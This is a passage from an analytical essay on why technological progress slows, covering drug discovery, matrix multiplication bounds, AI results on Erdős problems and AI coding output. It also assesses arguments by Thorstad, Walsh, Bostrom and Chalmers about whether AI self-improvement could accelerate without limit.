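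Even a flat number of drugs per billion dollars is a clear break from the earlier trend. If the number had kept halving every nine years, it would be about 70 percent lower in 2026 than in 2010. The Century of Biology reports about 50 approvals a year now, with no meaningful recent increase. If approvals have doubled while drugs per billion dollars stayed flat, research spending must have roughly doubled too.

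The blogger tlint101 gives a more optimistic estimate in *Talking About Eroom's Law*, with about 0.4 approvals per billion dollars for 2012 to 2015 and a small rise in the years to 2024. But the spending figures come from a trade association's survey of its members, while the approvals include every company's drugs. Small companies now submit about two-thirds of early trials. As their share of approvals grows, the ratio could rise without any improvement in research.

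The main explanation proposed is genetics. For some rare diseases and some types of cancer, researchers can now identify the faulty gene and the patients who carry it, then build a laboratory model with the same fault. These models predict results in patients unusually well. According to The Century of Biology, drugs with genetic support are two to three times as likely to succeed as others. Genetics has helped much less with common diseases, in which any single gene plays a small part.

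The upturn is smaller when measured by patients, because fewer people are eligible for each new drug. If the number of drugs doubled but each was for half as many people, the total number treated could stay the same. Drugs for small groups also tend to need smaller trials, so companies may have gained approvals by choosing cheaper targets as well as better candidates.

Fishing-out fits the reversal best. A new science should replenish used-up ideas, and the gains appeared mainly where genetics could supply new targets and better tests. The approval figures can't show whether the targets or the tests mattered more. If fishing-out is right, progress should slow again as companies work through the diseases with simple genetic causes, unless research finds another source of good models.

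A physical ceiling can't explain the upturn in drug development after 2010, since a ceiling does not rise when researchers learn something new. The evidence on interdependence and regulation is less clear. The body did not become simpler, and Scannell's explanation of the upturn does not rely on looser rules. The high cost of trials therefore did not prevent the upturn, but smaller trials may have reduced the effect of that cost on the average drug.

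Demand influenced which drugs companies pursued. High American prices for cancer drugs attracted so much money that, in Scannell's view, many companies are now working on a few targets, and more of their candidates may be failing as a result. He thinks the industry's returns on research have probably been below the cost of capital in recent years, apart from a possible small recovery that he credits mainly to the new weight-loss drugs. If investors respond by cutting budgets, shrinking demand could become a cause of slower progress across the industry. Approvals would then fall while the number of drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending held steady or rose, whereas between 1950 and 2010 approvals held steady while drugs per billion dollars fell.

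## Which causes a smarter designer could overcome

Genetics revived drug research after 2010 by giving researchers better targets and better tests, whereas decades of faster screening had helped them much less. So it matters in what way a designer is smarter. Four abilities are worth separating:

- Searching faster means trying more candidates in the same time or for the same money.
- Selecting better means rejecting bad candidates before anyone pays to build or test them.
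- Holding more knowledge means keeping more of a field, or more parts of one system, in mind at once.
- Forming new concepts means finding a kind of solution that the existing search left out.

A designer can have one of these abilities without the others. Drug companies' screening robots made searching faster but did not improve selection. Ted Hoff came up with the idea of the microprocessor but needed Federico Faggin's knowledge to turn it into a working chip. The table shows what each ability can do about each cause of a slowdown.

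| Cause | Faster search | Better selection | More knowledge | New concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on the job itself | nothing | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| Ceiling on one method | reaches it sooner | reaches it sooner | may know another method | can supply another method |
| Fishing-out | small or large gain, depending on the pool | fewer failed tests | more ideas to combine | can open a new pool |
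| Rising interdependence | little | fewer failed redesigns | keeps track of more links | can remove links |
| Shrinking demand | cheaper design only | cheaper design only | cheaper design only | cheaper design, or a product people want more |

The top row follows from the definition of a function bound. The other rows are less certain, and AI systems have recently provided some evidence on them.

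### Escaping a method bound

Matrix multiplication illustrates the difference between searching and forming a new concept, because AI systems have recently contributed both. A matrix is a grid of numbers. Each of the 16 entries in the product of two 4×4 matrices is a sum of four products, so the school method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks, so applying his method to the blocks, and again within each product of blocks, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

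In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications. AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to computer programs, tests the results automatically and builds on the best. Its method needed complex numbers, which take more computation to multiply. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) removed that requirement in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*. They used the problem's symmetries, which are changes of coordinates that turn one valid method into another with the same number of multiplications. One such change gave a method that needs only ordinary fractions.

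Dumas and colleagues also note that somebody had announced a similar result earlier, and that 47 multiplications were already enough in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. If the order of multiplication doesn't matter, as with ordinary numbers, a formula in *Fast Commutative Matrix Algorithm* (2019) needs only 46 for the 4×4 case. But programmers multiply large matrices by cutting them into blocks, and for blocks A × B usually differs from B × A. So 48 is a record only for methods that work on blocks.

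The gain is also small. Each time a program splits a matrix into a 4×4 grid of blocks, it saves one multiplication in 49 compared with Strassen's method. A matrix with 1,024 rows can be split this way five times, which saves about 10 percent of the multiplications.

Mathematicians compare methods for very large matrices by an exponent, *ω* (omega). Doubling the width of the matrices multiplies the work by 2^*ω*.

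| Method | Exponent | Work when the width doubles |
|---|---|---|
| School method | 3 | 8 times |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 7 times |
| 48 multiplications, 2025 | 2.79 | 6.9 times |
| Best methods from 1990 to 2024 | about 2.37 | 5.2 times |
| OpenAI, 2026 | 2.25 | 4.8 times |
| Function bound | 2 | 4 times |

The matrix multiplication exponent cannot fall below 2, because the answer depends on every entry in both matrices, and doubling their width quadruples the number of entries. Between 1990 and 2024 the best known exponent barely moved, from 2.376 to just under 2.372. Researchers were refining one approach, the laser method, which repeats a carefully chosen small calculation many times and extracts separate matrix products from the result. When the extracted products shared an input, the method undercounted their contribution.

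In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the matrix multiplication exponent *ω* is at most 2.25, in a release of more than 700 results that it credits to an AI model. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler proof. Its main step is a new rule that lets mathematicians add up the full contributions of pieces that share an input. The paper applies this rule to a small calculation that Strassen published in 1987 and gets a bound of 2.3212. That is lower than anyone had reached with the laser method, including a team that used AlphaEvolve to optimise it in 2026. Researchers could have reached 2.3212 any time after 1987 if they had known the rule.

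To get from there to 2.25, the proof applies the rule to multiplying polynomials. Let *P* measure how much matrix multiplication one can extract from the product of two polynomials with *a* coefficients each. The rule shows that *P* is at least *a*^(4/3). Since such a product needs only 2*a* − 1 multiplications, *P* is also at most (2*a* − 1)^(3/*ω*). Both bounds can hold for very large *a* only if 4/3 is no more than 3/*ω*, so *ω* is at most 2.25.

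The new approach has its own limit. According to Doğan and colleagues, Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam proved that one specified set of rules for breaking up and combining the polynomial products cannot give a lower exponent. They posted their proof in the same month as OpenAI's. Getting closer to 2 will require different rules or a different concept. The new bound alone is unlikely to make software faster, because the exponent ignores overheads and the laser-method algorithms are useless at any size a computer can store.

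### What faster search is worth

AlphaEvolve's record also shows that fast search works best when solutions are easy to check. A computer can test huge numbers of candidate methods for multiplying 4×4 matrices, for example, because checking each one takes only routine algebra. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) use the term generator–verifier gap for problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. They point out that most open problems in mathematics lack this gap because they ask for a proof of a general statement, not an object that a program can test.

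Even where ideas are easy to check, the gain from searching faster depends on how their quality is distributed. In the exponential pool, a designer who has always searched ten times as fast as a rival is about 2.3 points ahead after one year and after fifty. In the Pareto pool, the faster designer's best result is usually about 3.2 times as good as the rival's, and that ratio doesn't grow either. In the uniform pool, both designers soon come so close to the ceiling that buyers would hardly notice the difference.

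A one-time jump in search speed therefore brings a one-time gain, after which the fast designer improves at the same pace as the slow one. Search speed that keeps rising is much more valuable, because steady growth in the number of trials can sustain exponential progress in the Pareto pool. Forecasts of what AI researchers will achieve thus depend heavily on whether their speed rises once or continually.

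Where tests are expensive, choosing candidates better can substitute for testing them faster. A designer who could rule out nine in ten candidates by reasoning alone, without losing any good ones, would get as much from 100 tests as a rival gets from 1,000. In Scannell and Bosley's model of drug discovery, better tests likewise helped more than additional candidates.

### Whether difficulty depends on the searcher

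The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that smarter researchers can escape fishing-out. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he accepts that AI systems are good at holding large stocks of knowledge, which would ease the burden of knowledge. But he calls fishing-out "a feature of problems, not agents", so AI systems doing research would run into it as people do.

This could mean that every searcher finds less as it works through a pool. The search models support that claim, because in them records become rarer whoever makes the trials. It could also mean that the same problems are hard for everyone, but that is much less plausible. For example, the circuits of the 1960s could not handle Gallager's codes, while those of the 1990s could without great difficulty.

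Suppose a field has 1,000 open problems, of which people can solve 300 and a new AI system can also solve 300. If these are the same 300, the system adds nothing. If the system's 300 are a random selection, about 90 of them overlap with the people's, and it adds 210. Progress then stops at 510 until people or systems improve. On this view, a new kind of searcher brings a one-time gain, which ends when it has solved all the problems it can.

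Thorstad's reply to the philosopher David Chalmers leaves room for that gain. Chalmers had argued that small differences in ability can matter enormously, since Alan Turing could design a computer and an average person could not. Thorstad answers that this example comes from the start of computing, when easy ideas were plentiful, and that one cannot infer from it that such gains would continue. He also doubts that the difference in design ability was small. He grants that returns can be constant or rising early in a field, and says diminishing returns may not be a serious obstacle to modest advances on current knowledge. His argument is therefore a strong objection to unlimited progress but only a weak one to a large initial burst.

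Researchers can test both claims in mathematics, because people have worked on some problems for decades and a computer can check a formal proof. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture about this problem. Specialists had studied it for nearly 80 years, so the model evidently found some ideas that had been hard for them.

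OpenAI claims that a version of its Astra model solved ten problems for less than $2,000 each, and that none of them had seen progress on the main result for at least a decade. Willison (2026) points out in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that OpenAI did not disclose how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, therefore ran a test with a fixed list. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who catalogues Erdős's problems (not the economist who measured research productivity), picked the most difficult and interesting open ones, 68 conjectures in all. Each of five AI models got one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*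 (2026), published in September, GPT-6 Astra solved two and the other four models solved none.

Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets. Astra solved five conjectures across all its attempts, and Adamczewski and Bloom report what happened each time.

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
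| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others, tried two to five times each | 0 of 172 | none |

Astra succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts on five conjectures and never on the other 56. If the conjectures had been equally hard for it, its successes would have been scattered across the list. The 14 successes cost about $4,600, out of more than $220,000 spent on all attempts. At these budgets Astra could solve only a small pool of problems, and it soon ran out of them.

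Some of those problems were easier than their history suggested. Astra's argument on conjecture 74, about colouring infinite networks, is elementary, and Astra's six successes seem to include three distinct arguments. Conjecture 1 dates from 1931, and Erdős called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of whole numbers, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, in which no two selections have the same sum. Erdős asked whether the largest of *n* such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. Mathematicians had found sets in which the largest number was as low as 0.22 of 2^*n*, and Astra proved that this fraction can be as small as anyone likes if the set is large enough.

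By 29 October people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. Astra had failed to solve 12 of the 17 in Epoch AI's attempts. This fits the idea that a problem's difficulty depends on who is searching, since others solved problems that one model had not. But companies have disclosed little about how they obtain such results. OpenAI may have spent far more on each problem, or had mathematicians guide the work.

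Requiring a formal proof makes the test harder than ordinary mathematics. The written proof about unit distances took 18 pages, while the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on. Astra may therefore have had correct ideas that it couldn't formalise for $300. But a new searcher can also look better than it is if the problems it solves have been neglected. Adamczewski and Bloom say that many of the Erdős problems AI solved earlier were obscure and needed only slight changes to known techniques. Bloom chose the 68 problems partly to avoid this, and mathematicians had given most of them a great deal of attention.

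The test also provides little evidence about the ability to form new concepts, because Erdős had already supplied the questions. Adamczewski and Bloom observe that finding the right question is often the harder part of mathematical research, and that even a solution to a famous problem may only rearrange existing ideas. Mathematicians have not yet worked out how much of Astra's five solutions is new.

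Thorstad is probably right that any one searcher will run out of problems it finds easy, but the Erdős results suggest he is wrong if he means that the same problems are hard for everyone. How much this matters depends on how often a better searcher arrives. Mathematics got at least one within two months in 2026, but that record is too short to show how long the pace can last.

### Writing more code than anyone uses

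A designer who can hold more knowledge needs fewer specialists and can follow more of the links in a complex system. Such a designer should therefore help with the thinking that both kinds of complexity require, but not with the physical testing that made the aircraft bracket so expensive to change.

Software is the best place to look for this effect, because programmers already use AI heavily. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table gives their estimates for developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised.

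| Stage of production | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Requests to merge changes | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Part of the steep fall at the top may come from measurement, since AI tools can write longer code for the same job. The fall from 2.8 times as many commits to 1.3 times as many releases is harder to explain that way. Demirer and colleagues attribute it to the work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases.

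They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. To see what this implies, suppose that finished software depends equally on code and on review:

output = (½ × code^(−3) + ½ × review^(−3))^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 means an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If review stays at 1, doubling the code from 1 to 2 raises output by 21 percent, and unlimited code raises it by only 26 percent. A real project has several such stages, and each one reduces the gain further.

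The estimates come from developers who chose to adopt AI, so the tools may not have caused all of the increase. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by applying the same method to coding tools without AI. They also cite a randomised trial from 2025 in which AI tools made experienced developers 19 percent slower, though newer tools may perform differently. The bottleneck is not permanent. If AI systems learn to review code reliably, or write code that needs less review, more of the gain should reach the finished product, but writing code faster will not be enough.

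Demirer and colleagues tracked new apps in four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 in most of them, steeply in Apple's, but total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise in any of the four. A larger share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience.

This is roughly what to expect when supply becomes cheaper and demand stays the same. If an app costs $50,000 to make and earns $5 per user, its maker needs 10,000 users to break even. If AI cuts the cost to $5,000, the maker needs only 1,000. Apps for small groups then become worth making, although people have no more time to spend on apps.

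Cheaper design can therefore help people whom the market used to ignore. Demirer and colleagues doubt that this has happened on a large scale, because so many of the new apps have almost no users. They suggest that the apps may be poor or that people may need time to discover them, but their data can't distinguish between these explanations. Download counts also don't measure how much a niche app is worth to the few who use it. But the total has not grown, so a better supply of software has not by itself created more demand for it.

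### The speed of experiments

AI has produced its clearest results in mathematics, where nobody has to wait for an experiment. Most technologies improve through physical tests, which limit what better thinking can add.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, listed such limits in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He asks what, besides intelligence, a very capable AI system would need in order to make progress, and names five factors:

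- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and hardware takes time to build.
- Some fields lack data, so extra intelligence has little to work on. Particle physicists, for example, can learn only as much as their accelerators let them measure.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for even a very capable mind to predict far ahead.
- People impose constraints, including laws, the rules for clinical trials and a reluctance to change their habits.
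- Physical laws set limits that no one can break.

Physical laws set the physical ceilings, and human constraints include regulation and some forms of weak demand. Slow experiments and scarce data don't fall under any of the four causes. They hold back a technology throughout its life, so they don't usually explain why its progress has slowed, but they limit how much a smarter designer could speed it up.

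Suppose a project needs ten rounds of work, each with one month of design and five months of testing, for a total of 60 months. A designer who needs no time to think would finish in 50 months, which is 17 percent sooner. If the designer also chooses what to test so well that four rounds are enough, the project takes 20 months. If a new kind of test then gives the same answer in one month, the project takes four months. Running all the tests at once would also save time, but only if no test depends on the result of another.

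Amodei expects intelligence to get around many of these limits eventually, for instance through new experiments that replace slow ones. He predicts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. His main argument is that more than half of the progress in biology comes from a few powerful tools, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, that appear about once a year. He thinks AI could increase that rate tenfold or more. CRISPR supports the idea that some discoveries go unmade for lack of someone to look for them, since biologists knew of the bacterial system behind it for about 25 years before anyone used it to edit genes.

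Like Strassen's 1987 calculation, however, CRISPR is a success recognised in hindsight. Nobody has counted the equally promising bacterial systems that turned out to be useless, or worked out how many experiments it took to tell them from the useful ones. Amodei also leads a company that sells AI, so he has an interest in the optimistic answer. In drug development, a new laboratory tool shortens human trials only if it reduces the number of trials or patients needed.

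Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) questions the assumption that a shortage of skilled workers is the main thing holding back new technologies. It argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI will become but very little about how difficult particular technologies are. It suggests choosing one technology, making some assumptions about the AI workers, such as their number and speed, and then estimating how long development would take. As evidence that such studies can work, it cites Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that liquid fuels could drive a rocket fast enough for space travel. Engineers still had to build and test the engines, and no rocket reached space until 1944.

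## How arguments about superhuman capability confuse the causes

Epoch AI recommends studying one technology at a time, but few people in the debate about superhuman AI do this. Most treat intelligence as a single quantity that will either grow faster and faster or level off. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could build one better still. The modern version, which Thorstad calls the singularity hypothesis, is that the general intelligence of self-improving AI systems will grow at an accelerating rate until it is several orders of magnitude above the human level. People on both sides cite the history of other technologies, especially computer chips, and often use evidence about one cause of slowdown to support a claim about another.

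### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. He gives five reasons to doubt that its growth would then keep accelerating.

| Reason | Evidence he uses | What the evidence bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence | The size of the growth claimed | No cause, only the burden of proof |
| Good ideas become harder to find | Drug approvals, crop yields, research effort on chips | Falling research productivity, whatever the cause |
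| Bottlenecks | The slowest step in an algorithm, and the time it takes to build mines and factories | Ceilings on single components, and slow construction |
| Physical constraints | Heat in chips, the price of chip plants, transistors near atomic size | Ceilings on one method, and money |
| Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power | Chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasts | The choice of performance measure |

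Thorstad uses Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, to show both that ideas get harder to find and that physical constraints slow progress. For harder ideas, he cites the eighteenfold rise in research effort that Bloom and colleagues found. For physical constraints, he cites the heat in dense circuits, the billions of dollars that a new plant costs, and transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom. If research became harder because transistors were approaching atomic size, he has counted one obstacle twice, and a forecast based on both would overstate the chance that progress stops. If each obstacle has an even chance of stopping progress, two independent obstacles together have a 75% chance of stopping it, compared with 50% for one.

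The overlap is only partial. The smallest features on a chip in 1971 were about 10,000 nanometres across, or tens of thousands of atoms, so atomic size can't explain the early part of the rise in effort. The price of a new plant stops progress only when buyers no longer pay enough to cover it, which is a matter of demand, not a physical limit. The atomic limit applies to shrinking flat transistors in silicon, so it constrains only that method. Thorstad accepts that researchers may find ways round such constraints, but expects growth to slow while they look.

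The best reply is that AI can improve through software while the chips stay the same, so a slowdown in chips does not settle whether AI will keep improving. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that a company can put a better AI system to work on its own research almost immediately, whereas new hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction. But software research also uses up its easy ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already made: removing duplicated text from training data and choosing the right balance between model size and the amount of data.

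Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks rests on the same arithmetic as Brooks's argument about software. If a tenth of the work stays as slow as before, the whole process can run at most ten times as fast. That tenth may stay slow for different reasons. A search algorithm may already be close to the best possible, which is an example of a ceiling. A chip factory takes years to build however good its design, and that delay is not one of the four causes.

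The slow share need not stay at a tenth. If AI systems learn to do nine-tenths of the remaining work, the limit on the speedup rises from ten times to a hundred. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which progress keeps accelerating despite tasks that are hard to automate, if automation spreads fast enough through both software and hardware research. They add that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate. Even if the slow share stayed at a tenth permanently, the acceleration would end only after research had become ten times as fast.

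Thorstad's last reason depends on how capability is measured. He cites a survey in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings and in several scientific tasks. But chess ratings are logarithmic. An extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Walsh (2016), also a sceptic, concedes in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that exponential growth in intelligence is linear on a logarithmic scale.

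Thorstad invited his opponents to name a measure that rises exponentially. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has since published one: the length of the tasks that a system completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Tadepalli reports that this length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, or roughly sevenfold a year. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite growth of four- to fivefold a year in the computing power used for training. On METR's measure, performance has at least kept pace with computing power, although better software accounts for part of the gain. People can reasonably disagree about whether task length or chess rating is the better measure of intelligence, but neither identifies a cause of slowdown.

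### The complexity brake and Walsh's series

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves argued that a "complexity brake" slows progress towards understanding human thought. In the passage that Walsh quotes, they observe that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more they have to expand their theories. This is the burden of knowledge, applied to the study of the mind. The argument needs three premises:

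1. Building more intelligent machines requires a scientific understanding of thought.
2. That understanding requires ever more specialised knowledge.
3. Researchers can absorb such knowledge only slowly.

The last premise is the weakest when the researchers are AI systems, which can hold far more knowledge than one specialist. Thorstad accepts this, although he is on the same side as Allen and Greaves. The premise about understanding thought is doubtful too. According to Walsh, the gains in speech and image recognition up to 2016 came largely from bigger data sets and deeper neural networks, which engineers could build without a theory of the mind.

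Walsh instead takes the brake to mean that the problems AI must solve to become more intelligent may get harder faster than AI improves. That is fishing-out, and a researcher with a perfect memory would still face it. So the same phrase covers two obstacles, and AI systems are well placed to reduce one but perhaps not the other.

Walsh also offers a numerical argument. Suppose each generation of an AI system improves on the last, but by only half as much as the generation before it did. The system can go on improving for ever and never get beyond doubling its intelligence. If it starts at 1 and the first gain is 0.5, the total is

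1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 2

The limit of 2 comes entirely from how fast the gains shrink, not from any physical law, so other rates give very different results. In each row of the table, the system starts at 1 and first gains 0.5.

| How later gains shrink | After 10 generations | After 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each is half the one before | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Each is nine-tenths of the one before | 4.3 | 6.0 | 6 |
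| The *n*th gain is 1/*n* of the first | 2.5 | 3.6 | none |
| They do not shrink | 6 | 51 | none |

In the third row, the gains shrink as they do in the exponential pool of the search models. The system in that row has no limit, but it takes more than 12,000 generations to overtake the one that stops at 6. The size of the early gains can therefore matter more in practice than whether a series has a limit.

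Walsh's evidence is that AI researchers have often made quick progress on a problem and then struggled to improve further. This supports the idea that gains shrink, but capability has a limit only if they shrink fast enough, and he gives no data on the rate. The series also counts generations rather than years. If the first generation took a year and each later one took half as long as the last, the system would reach its limit within two years.

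Some of Walsh's other arguments do concern ceilings. No computer program can correctly answer every case of an undecidable problem, however fast or clever it is, and some other problems need so much computation that even exponential improvement is not enough. These function bounds also apply to people. They rule out a machine that can solve everything, but they don't prevent machines from rising well above human ability. Walsh predicted in 2016 that AI would surpass people within 30 or 40 years, and doubted only the runaway growth.

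One of the objections he considered strongest is that a system can become good at a task without becoming good at improving itself. He noted that people had devised all the advances in learning algorithms, which was fair in 2016 but is now out of date. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. These are Anthropic's own estimates, and AI could do much of the work without finding the most important ideas.

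### How much room Forethought finds

The opposite argument starts from how far AI is from its limits. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a short note that the research organisation Forethought presents as rough work, measures this distance in effective compute. Effective compute is the amount of computation available, adjusted for how well the software uses it. Doubling the number of chips doubles effective compute, and so does halving the operations a program needs for the same result.

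| Source of improvement | Present position | Assumed limit | Room in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 10²⁹ operations to train a model | 10²⁴ operations for a human lifetime of learning, then 4 to 10 orders of magnitude beyond that | 9 to 15, midpoint 12 |
| Chip technology | 10¹³ operations per joule | 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule | about 6 |
| Chip production | AI uses 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity | 10 to 30 percent of a supply 3,000 times as large | about 5 |

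Together these add up to 23 orders of magnitude, or about 32 if solar panels in space could capture all of the sun's energy. The three estimates depend on different kinds of limits.

The figure for chip technology comes closest to a physical ceiling, because it uses Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit and assumes that each operation erases about ten bits. Forethought notes that circuits that never erase information might go further, so the figure is still a limit on one method. Chips of the present kind can improve only about 200-fold, or two orders of magnitude. The other four orders of magnitude in the figure depend on replacing those chips with something that nobody has yet built.

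The software figure is based on human learning, not a physical law. A person learns a great deal with about 10²⁴ operations, so it must be possible to learn that much with so few. Forethought compares this with a 2025 guess at how many operations training GPT-6 would take. The comparison assumes that a computer operation is as useful as a brain operation. If a brain operation is 100 times as useful, the first five orders of magnitude become three, and if it is 100 times less useful, they become seven.

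Forethought adds another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude because the brain is not the best possible learner. People spend little of their lives in focused study, their learning materials could be better, and evolution had to build the brain within biological limits. These are sensible reasons to expect room for improvement, but the 4 to 10 figure is a judgement. The resulting range of 9 to 15 orders of magnitude spans a factor of a million, which the midpoint of 12 hides.

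Chip production depends on what people want as well as on energy. AI could take 30 percent of the world's electricity only if people chose to give it that much. Forethought says it leaves out human constraints.

Even when a technology is far from its limits, further progress can be difficult. Forethought acknowledges that progress could slow long before the limits because of diminishing returns, regulation or other factors. Twelve orders of magnitude are about 40 doublings. If each doubling of total research produced two doublings of software efficiency, an improvement of that size would take a million times as much research as people have already done. If it produced one doubling, the same improvement would take a trillion times as much, and if it produced half a doubling, 10²⁴ times. At the threefold yearly improvement that Cunningham and colleagues use for recent software, it would take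 about 25 years, provided that the pace held.

Effective compute also differs from capability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate, from past models, that a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points to Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, roughly the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. If the relationship held, 12 orders of magnitude of effective compute would add about 12 such gaps, but nobody can test it so far outside the data.

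### Recalcitrance and the proportionality thesis

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom put the whole question into one formula, which Thorstad quotes:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the quality-weighted design effort that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. Optimization power is what economists call research effort in other technologies, and recalcitrance is the inverse of what they call research productivity. The one difference is that recalcitrance measures gains in units instead of percentages.

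A physical ceiling, fishing-out, interdependence and the burden of knowledge all raise recalcitrance, the formula's denominator. Only shrinking demand lowers the numerator, by cutting effort. Like the identity that Bloom and colleagues use, the formula is true by definition and can't be used to identify a cause. But a forecast depends on how recalcitrance changes as intelligence rises, and that differs from cause to cause. The table assumes that AI does all the design work, so that effort rises in proportion to intelligence.

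| Recalcitrance as intelligence rises | Possible reason | Growth in intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in inverse proportion | Each advance makes the next easier | Reaches infinity in a finite time |
| Stays the same | Helps and hindrances cancel | Exponential |
| Rises in proportion | Fishing-out or interdependence | A straight line |
| Becomes infinite at a certain level | A ceiling | Levels off |

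Bostrom's calculation uses the first row. He supposes that a roughly constant design effort has been doubling the capacity of AI systems every 18 months, as Moore's law and better software together might suggest. Constant effort would then bring gains proportional to capacity, so recalcitrance must be falling in inverse proportion to capacity. Once AI systems supply the effort, effort rises while recalcitrance falls. In his model, as Thorstad reports it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting value after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

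Thorstad objects that the effort was not constant, since research on chips rose eighteenfold, and concludes that recalcitrance has been rising. That does not follow, because Bostrom defines recalcitrance as the effort needed for each extra unit of intelligence. The effort needed to double transistor numbers did rise, but on Guzey and colleagues' figures the effort per extra transistor fell about 64,000-fold. If intelligence rose in proportion to transistor numbers, recalcitrance would have fallen almost as fast as Bostrom assumed.

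The better objection is that intelligence has not risen in step with transistor counts. Thorstad points out that the number of transistors on a leading chip grew about 33-million-fold in fifty years, but that few people would call computers 33 million times as intelligent as they were in 1972. So even if the history of chips is as favourable as Bostrom needs, his argument fails because it uses the wrong measure of performance.

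The philosopher David Chalmers's proportionality thesis is that whenever intelligence rises, the ability to design intelligent systems rises at least in proportion. A system 10 percent more intelligent than its designers could then design a successor at least 10 percent more intelligent than itself. After 50 successive gains of 10 percent, the latest system would be about 117 times as intelligent as the first. But if each percentage gain is nine-tenths of the one before it, so that 10 percent is followed by 9 and then 8.1, intelligence never exceeds about 2.65 times its starting level.

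Any of the causes that raise recalcitrance could shrink the gains in this way, and the thesis excludes them all. Chalmers supports it with the example of Alan Turing. Thorstad objects that the example comes from the early days of computing and that Chalmers treats intelligence and design ability as the same. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. Chalmers could restate the thesis in terms of design ability alone, but Turing's machines had no obvious design ability of their own.

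### Returns to software research

Economists who study AI research have turned this dispute into a number that they can try to measure. In models of AI improving AI, *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of the total research done so far. With the exponents from the idea production function,

*r* = *λ* ÷ (1 − *φ*)

where *λ* allows for duplicated work and *φ* for the effect of past ideas on new ones. If efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily, *r* is simply the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

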